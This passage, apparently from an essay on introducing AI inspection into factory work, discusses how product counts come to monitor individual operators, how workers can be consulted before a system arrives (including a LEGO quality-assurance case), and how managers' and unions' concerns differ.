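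A plant can also end up monitoring its operators without planning to. The camera above the hood line tracks products and shows supervisors a running count. Now that the station has one operator instead of three, the count measures an individual's output rather than a team's. A plant that wants honest reports of AI errors should decide in advance who may see such figures, because an operator who stops to examine a doubtful hood lowers her own count.

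### Asking operators before the system arrives

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces one established way of consulting workers to Scandinavia in the 1970s. Trade unions and researchers developed it together because they feared that computers would replace workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Unions sought a say in how companies introduced computers rather than simply resisting them. Elmqvist and colleagues write that workers resisted change less because they had influence over it.

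They apply the same approach to AI. In one case, quality-assurance workers at LEGO helped design an AI measuring aid. The workers rejected augmented-reality glasses in favour of ordinary displays, and learning this after buying the glasses would have cost more.

Many companies that consult people about AI do it too late or too narrowly. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research finding that most participation came after developers had made the main design decisions, and other research finding that most projects only informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. Inspectors who first see a system during installation can improve the wording on the screen, but by then the company may already have budgeted for one person at a station that used to have three, with no time for checking.

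The documented worries of managers and unions overlap less than one might hope. The managers in Herrmann's case wanted to stop employees from adjusting the AI to avoid work. The European Trade Union Confederation's published position on machinery mainly concerns safety and who is accountable for failures. Neither group's worries cover the technician's missing 40 minutes. She and her manager could work out that figure together in an afternoon, using last month's warnings and a walk round the plant.
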